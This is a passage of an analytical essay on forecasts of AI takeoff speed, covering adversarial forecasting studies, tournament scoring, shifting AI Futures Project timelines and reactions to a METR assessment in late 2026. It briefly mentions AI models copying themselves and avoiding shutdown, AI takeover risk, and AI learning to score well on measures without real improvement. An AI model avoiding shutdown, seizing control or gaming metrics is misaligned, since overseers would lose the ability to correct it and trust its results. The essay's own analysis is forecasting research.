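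Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group mostly described its opponents' case as the opponents did. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The first argument on the concerned group's list was that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left this out of their account of the concerned group's case, although one of their own main arguments was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The omission matters because the two arguments imply different default outcomes.

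### What would have changed their minds?

The researchers also wanted to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the participants thought of about 250 and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate should be if it didn't happen.

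The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30. If METR didn't find them, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely. On average, then, they could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

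So even answering the best near-term question would leave almost all of the disagreement in place, and the gap would narrow mainly because the concerned side would become less worried. Other pairs would react differently, though. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which is roughly a tenfold increase in the odds but a rise of only 0.9 percentage points.

Three of the other questions were close to the takeoff debate, and another was about mathematics. The table gives each group's median estimates. The last two columns show the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and, after the slash, if it doesn't:

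| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk, concerned | Risk, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computing needed to match the best AI in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| An AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
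| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The first event would be very strong evidence of a fast takeoff. If software efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a 100-fold gain in one month is five years of normal progress. Participants in both groups tended to read it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The median sceptic would still put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.3%, so most of the sceptics' confidence must rest on something other than takeoff speed. Their written comments suggest it rests on the beliefs that killing everybody is very hard, that AI may have no reason to try, and that people would respond to the first signs of danger.

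This limits what we can learn about takeoff from the study. A sceptic could have been convinced that takeoff would be fast. That would be a big change of mind in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but it would hardly have affected the main forecast.

The growth question is the closest to Christiano's test, since an economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. The highest probability any sceptic gave for such growth (11.2%) was below the lowest from the concerned group (15%). Such growth would have led ten participants to raise their estimate of the risk, eight to lower it and four to leave it unchanged. Some thought an AI capable of causing so much growth would be dangerous, while others thought the growth would show that people could control very powerful AI.

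The event in the last row has presumably happened, given the mathematical results of 2026. The sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group had, but neither group expected it to change their views much. By their own estimates, it should leave the median sceptic at 0.12% and make the concerned group slightly less worried. Christiano, by contrast, had planned to change his view of takeoff substantially if an AI won an Olympiad gold medal.

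However, people may not know how they would react. The researchers asked twice how high the risk would be if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate without any incidents. They also often said that new policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several later changed their forecasts because of policy. The 5% figure is therefore a rough guide to how persuadable these people were, and a future event might move them much more than they expected.

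For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster from the tournament put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would go up to 1%. If at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go down from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers wouldn't change their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that people they trusted would only change their minds because of convincing new evidence, and weren't simply planning to copy their peers. But that means each side expected the other to change its mind for bad reasons, which partly explains why the two sides can still disagree after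 seeing the same evidence.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about longer periods and a wider range of disasters. These included AI killing half of humanity or making people's lives very bad, as well as extinction, and they could result from accidents, from people misusing AI or from an AI's own goals. The median estimates were:

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
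|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

Part of this agreement comes from widening the definition. Under the wider definition, the concerned group's estimate for the period before 2100 is about five times the sceptics', compared with about 200 times for existential catastrophe. The rest comes from the longer period, because the sceptics expect a similar amount of trouble, but over centuries.

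Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

This is the clearest sign in either study that takeoff was part of the disagreement. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people long after AI could do most of them, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. These views are close to the weak-links argument and to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption. But the question was about power, so an answer of 2450 doesn't have to mean slow AI progress. Someone who expected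 superintelligence within months of human-level AI, but expected people to keep control of it, could give the same answer.

### Would other people have moved more?

The second study chose people whose views were already far apart. The tournament's median AI expert, who put the chance of extinction at 3%, would have been too worried for the sceptical group, and an expert who put existential catastrophe at a similar level wouldn't have been worried enough for the other group. The study therefore left out most people in the middle, who may be the easiest to persuade. The lack of change in participants' views is good evidence about people with firm views, but little evidence about a reader who is new to the question.

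The tournament had a different selection problem. About 42% of its experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups was therefore partly a gap between communities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. In the second study, the sceptics spent about 80 hours on the arguments and hardly changed their views, which favours the second explanation, at least for people who begin as sceptics.

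*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports very different numbers from a very different audience, people who attended an evening at Harvard devoted to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if nobody held back its development. That condition makes the estimate higher than an ordinary forecast would be, and people who go to such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with. The survey had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that talks persuade people, but it shows how much the typical answer depends on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

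The wording may matter most for very small probabilities. In a public survey the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had a view. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the dispute is about whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%. In the second study, the lowest sceptical forecast rose a thousandfold, from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%, which makes no practical difference.

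This kind of exercise also rarely converts anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for a disagreement about the year 2100. So the small movement among the 22 participants isn't strong evidence that they were especially stubborn.

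### Scoring the short-term forecasts

The sceptics deserve to be taken seriously mainly because most of them had excellent forecasting records. Another reader of the institute's summary argued that if an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with good records, it probably isn't strong enough to justify much confidence. But the superforecasters earned those records on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts out to 2100.

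In 2025 the institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the average probabilities they gave in 2022 to what actually happened:

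| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because most of the surprise in all of them comes from language models improving faster than people expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1. Either way, the results are evidence about how fast AI was improving between 2022 and 2025, and both sides of the takeoff debate could have expected that pace.

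Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, though the climate experts weren't necessarily the same people as the AI experts.

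The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about the long term, and the correlations were all close to zero. This counts against trusting whichever side has the better record, but the test is weak. The accuracy score mixes AI with topics such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so a link between forecasting AI well and worrying about it might not show up.

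Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would also look accurate until a sudden jump happened, so their success is only weak evidence that progress will be smooth.

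### Did anyone ask them again?

The participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The 2025 scores use those forecasts, so they measure how wrong the participants were but not whether being wrong changed their minds. The institute doesn't appear to have published a second survey of all 169 participants.

The second study did go back to eleven of the sceptics about six months later. By then they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and their median forecast was still only 0.1%. The organisers had picked them for their low forecasts, so they don't represent the rest. Even so, GPT-4 surprised a lot of people, and it evidently didn't make this group very worried.

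Sceptics have seen much more evidence since May 2023. According to the institute, superforecasters had given, on average, less than a 10% chance to the AI results that arrived by mid-2025. AI then went on to solve famous mathematical problems and write most of the leading laboratories' code. A sceptic who believed in 2023 that AI wouldn't matter much for a long time would have good reason to reconsider. But most of the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, so they might change when they expect it without changing their view of the danger.

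In 2025 the institute said it was setting up a panel of experts to forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should make changes of mind much easier to track. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, as Todd's extrapolation suggests, a fast takeoff could be over before the institute can score those forecasts.

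## How did the AI risk community move, up to November 2026?

The people who worry most about AI catastrophe form a loose community of researchers, forecasters and bloggers, many of whom post on the forum LessWrong. Nobody seems to have surveyed them regularly about takeoff speed, so the best record of their opinions is what some of them wrote at the time. That record is skewed because a few people write a great deal and because people are more likely to post when they have changed their minds.

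### From a basement to a big laboratory

Early on, the best-known writers took sudden takeoffs like Yudkowsky's basement scenario very seriously, and Bostrom's 2014 book brought the idea to a much larger audience. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay for LessWrong readers, starts from the impression that many people expect runaway self-improvement once AI nears human ability.

Gradual views seem to have become more common after Christiano's 2018 essay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, even the concerned group gave a median 15% chance of a hundredfold efficiency gain within a month. By 2025 Byrnes thought most AI safety researchers had dismissed his idea of a sudden takeoff started by a small team. Neither piece of evidence shows that individuals changed their minds. The community grew a lot in these years, and people who joined while language models were steadily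 improving may never have expected a sudden jump.

Fast scenarios returned to prominence in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, an AI company fully automates its programming around the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. That is well within the two years that Yudkowsky allowed for a foom in 2008, but the route is much closer to Christiano's. The company is large and rich, and it has mediocre AI researchers before it has excellent ones. Someone who accepted Christiano's case for gradual technical progress could therefore find the scenario plausible without believing that a small project in a basement could suddenly build superintelligence.

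People inside the AI companies were saying similar things. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He called this a reluctant view, based on public information, and said he didn't know how to wrap his head around it. Anthropic may benefit when people believe its products will soon become far more powerful, but Clark is also well placed to know how its research works.

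### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts, so its changes of mind are unusually easy to follow. It first moved its forecasts later, as progress in 2025 turned out slower than in the scenario. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a similar disappointment. He had seen reasonably good arguments that AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. Instead, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days in 2024 but involved no very large jumps.

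In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were moving about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

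At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon scored either 104% or 66%, because the curve that the group originally published contained an error and didn't match its own model. They thought the lower overall figure was the better guide.

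The forecasts then moved earlier. These are the authors' median dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
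| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reminded readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had promised to update in both directions, and gave two main reasons for their shorter timelines. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

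The first reason is a measurement, but the second is an impression, which lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median moved by around a year and a half, so the impression could account for roughly a third of the shift.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The update combined this method with others to reach the medians in the table. Lifland's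 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and even people using the same model and much of the same data were far from agreeing.

All these dates are for when takeoff would start. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The August update gave the fastest takeoffs a lower probability because its model now accounts for the training run needed to put new software improvements to use. So the group became more worried about how soon takeoff would start and slightly less worried that it would be extremely fast.

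### Three weeks in November

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The next day Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and within days Mowshowitz wrote that it had moved many people towards shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Patel published his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) on 13 November and his podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) three days later.

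The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun shortening his timelines. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he wrote that Christiano's interview gave further reason to do so. Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pushed back.

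| | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (August 2026) | AI research slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder around January 2030 (August 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
| Christiano | 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 (February 2022) | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down |
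| Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (early 2026) | Superintelligence by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Häggström | Enormous changes years away | Enormous changes possibly months away |
| Davidson | Expected less speed-up from AI than METR found | Full automation of AI research much sooner, and an explosion moderately more likely |
| Tadepalli | Largely agreed with METR's findings (earlier in November) | Doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027 |
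| Naam | No sign of AI progress speeding up (September 2026) | Still thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Christiano's earlier figure is nearly five years old, so METR can't be responsible for the whole change. An Automated Coder is also an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland therefore moved further than his two dates suggest.

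### The AI Futures Project's under-4% surprise

If the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

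They responded by forecasting the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending the company's figures for how much of its research was automated by AI gave late 2027. In their old model, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. They forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

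Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also comes from the far tail of a model that had just made a bad prediction. If the model was wrong because it left something out, the few histories that matched may have reached the right speed for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the cause of the error but said they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

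The measurement may also have been wrong. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, and that METR's researchers would report such a speed-up 70% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. Their report should then raise the 4% to only about 16%, because a mistaken estimate is still the more likely explanation. If the person started at 20%, the report should raise it to 54%. The AI Futures Project doesn't rely only on its model, so its real starting point may have been well above 4%. But METR said that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so a forecast shouldn't treat the 1.7 figure as certain.

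### What changed for Christiano, Patel and Davidson

Christiano used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Patel describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of AI taking over in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He argued that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen.

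Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. That seems right about the mechanism, since Christiano still expects AI to take over more and more of AI research without needing a single secret discovery.

But the timing matters for takeoff speed too. In 2018 Christiano expected AI to transform the world economy before anyone built superintelligence. World output isn't close to doubling in four years, and it wouldn't have time to do so first if superintelligence arrived within 12 months. In 2022 he put the chance of a fast takeoff ever happening at 30%. He now gives about the same probability to something that looks very similar happening within a year. That wouldn't be the gradual transformation he used to describe, though it might still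 count as slow by his own test.

Patel had been a prominent sceptic of short timelines. His June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", called AI systems' inability to keep learning on the job a huge bottleneck. He still thinks current models lack this ability. In his replies to critics, he points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. However, he no longer thinks a laboratory has to fix this before it can automate AI research. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as flexibly as people do.

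One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because AI systems can learn to score well on a measure without getting better at what it stands for. Patel replied that AI research has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better training data accounted for more of the progress than better model designs in the main stage of training between 2019 and 2026. The data improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, which didn't require expertise in other fields.

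*AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post from 18 November, shows how much Wu's objection could change a forecast. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting a researcher's judgment into two skills, telling whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale and telling whether a better score means a better model. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model's date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. Nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at the second skill, so a forecast of 2027 relies partly on a guess about that rate.

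Davidson thought people were treating two separate conclusions as one. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first step now looked much stronger to him, because about two years of ordinary progress had provided far more labour than he would have guessed. The second looked only slightly stronger. A doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips, but chips could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The third step looked a bit stronger.

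In a more confident version posted six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views, and that anyone who accepted that progress was faster had to think at least one of the steps was stronger than before. The later version adds an exception for the case where hiring or experiment compute had also sped up significantly. This exception is important because the published evidence doesn't show how much either grew.

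### Were people fixing an earlier mistake?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but complains that many people should have made them months earlier. He asks why they waited for METR's findings before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace, and what they had expected METR to find. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

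His question can be made precise. If someone gives a view a 20% chance and is 70% sure that a coming report will support it, that support should raise their probability to at most 20% divided by 0.7, or about 29%, even if the view guaranteed the report's finding. So someone who expected METR to find a large acceleration, and then jumped from 20% to 50% when it did, had either started too low or overreacted.

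The AI Futures Project can answer that the finding really did surprise it, though Mowshowitz could reply that it had enough information not to be surprised. Anthropic's staff survey in April had put the coding speed-up at fourfold, and in August Kokotajlo used a figure of two. He had good reasons for going lower, because he was also taking into account METR's trial with developers, which had found a much smaller speed-up, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Staff might also tend to overestimate how much their company's product helps them. Once METR's researchers had seen the internal data and reached a similar conclusion, it made sense to discount the company's claims less.

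The complaint is therefore only partly fair. It applies more to people who had ignored the companies' statements than to people who had considered and discounted them. It doesn't apply very well to Patel either, since he says his views had been changing over three months, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

Five people shifted their views in the same fortnight, but this is much weaker evidence than five independent shifts would be. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest single source of evidence, Davidson was responding to the same report, and Häggström was partly responding to Christiano.

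### The people who held back

Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on reflection he became less comfortable with it. He called the way people were updating "suspiciously asymmetric". One of his objections was that METR studied the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines accept may come soon. They think AI will then struggle to collect the data it needs to master other kinds of work, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that.

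Tadepalli also thinks the reported speed-ups are implausible. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, making researchers seven times as fast multiplies progress by 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute would cancel this out. So if AI really made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. By a similar calculation, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

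OpenAI asked its own researchers a question like this. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The same formula converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is not quite fair, because the answer leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. OpenAI may also have gained less from AI than Anthropic. Still, asking people what they would give up seems likely to produce more careful answers than asking how many times faster they feel.

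Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind had closed much of the gap in public models, although its research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. That would be hard to explain if AI's help with research now decided which company was ahead.

Like Tadepalli, Naam relied on data from inside OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He argued that the gap was growing and that forecasters should update towards slower progress.

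AI can still speed up research a lot by doing short tasks, if researchers check the results and try again when it fails. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against AI replacing researchers soon than against AI already helping them a lot. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic might also be well ahead of its rivals. Naam discusses both objections. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company had released so little, and he called it irresponsible for the company to redact the most compelling evidence while saying AI would soon double its pace of progress.

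Hanson, Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published new takeoff forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In his September note, Narayanan had already predicted that even full task automation would cause no sudden change, which is compatible with METR's finding that AI mostly speeds people up. He pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. But he thought a fully closed loop without people could threaten human control, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

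Williams is broadly sympathetic to these doubts. He thinks a responsible AI sceptic should accept that AI is improving rapidly and not assume that machines can never match human abilities. Such a sceptic doubts that change will be as fast or as large as people predict, partly because that would be unprecedented. But Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks the people who predict such change, whom he affectionately calls crazy, have the better record of forecasting AI capabilities.

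His main conclusion is that those people are at least right about the direction of change. This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is a fad, but it hardly helps settle the dispute over takeoff, which has always been about speed and scale.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is close to the kind of sceptic Williams describes. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed whether a software intelligence explosion was coming soon. Erdil, who had in mind one that might produce ten years of progress in six months, gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He said the evidence wasn't good enough to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

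Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he expected. Both considered even the lower figure high enough that the world needs a serious plan. Moving Erdil from 20% to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, or 9 to 1 if he started at 10%. A few strong results could do that. In 2023 Hanson gave his narrower scenario less than 1%, so moving him to 50% would take a ratio of more than 99 to 1.

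Their central forecasts are still very different. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

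## Why can the same evidence leave both sides where they were?

Erdil and Kokotajlo had the same public evidence in November 2026, and their forecasts were still far apart. One of them may be reasoning badly, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because people who reason well can also disagree after seeing the same evidence. We therefore have to look at how both good and bad reasoning can keep a disagreement going.

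### The arithmetic of small updates

Suppose one person gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance and another gives it 2%. Both accept that some new result is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. The first person's odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. The second person's rise from 1:49 to 2:49, or about 4%. Both have updated correctly, but the first person's odds are still 49 times the second's, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from 48 to about 63 percentage points.

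At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the two groups' median estimates of AI catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 208 in odds. Here is what stronger evidence would do to both pairs:

| Strength of the evidence | Began at 50% | Began at 2% | Began at 20% | Began at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 4% | 33% | 0.24% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 17% | 71% | 1.2% |
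| 100 to 1 | 99% | 67% | 96% | 11% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.6% | 55% |

Even evidence of 10 to 1, which is stronger than almost anything in this dispute, would leave both pairs further apart in percentage points than they began, and only very strong evidence would make such people appear to agree.

This explains some of the apparent stubbornness. When the institute went back to eleven of the sceptics after GPT-4, their median was still 0.1%. If GPT-4 was 2-to-1 evidence of danger, a perfect reasoner would have moved from 0.1% to 0.2%, and eleven people are too few to distinguish that from no change.

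But small updates should add up. Six independent results, each twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't, would raise someone's probability of a fast takeoff from 2% to 57%. Ten would raise it from 0.12% to 55%. A sceptic who hasn't moved after many surprising results has to argue that each was weaker evidence than that, or that they weren't independent. The second argument is often fair, since nearly all of the surprises came from improvements in language models.

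### Agreed facts, disputed causes

So far the two people have agreed about how strong the evidence is. In practice people usually don't, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) offer a reason in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then looked for clashes between optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments by people who had never debated each other. They called a clash a root if it didn't depend on any other clash.

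They found 12,761 roots in about 7,500 pairs of arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of roots | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement about moral values. The newer figures are slightly less clear-cut, but values still account for only a small part of the disagreement between the two sides.

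One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is close to the takeoff question, and whether the world could recover from a failure. More broadly, Koçak and her co-authors found that optimists tend to describe AI as something people design, while pessimists tend to describe it as something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

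People with different beliefs about causes assign different likelihood ratios to the same fact. Suppose two people accept that AI writes over 90% of a laboratory's code. This is strong evidence of a feedback loop for the one who thinks programming limits the speed of research, but hardly evidence at all for the one who thinks chips for experiments limit it. Neither has misread the figure, so a better estimate of it wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They need to test the causal claim, for example by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing, as Cunningham and colleagues propose.

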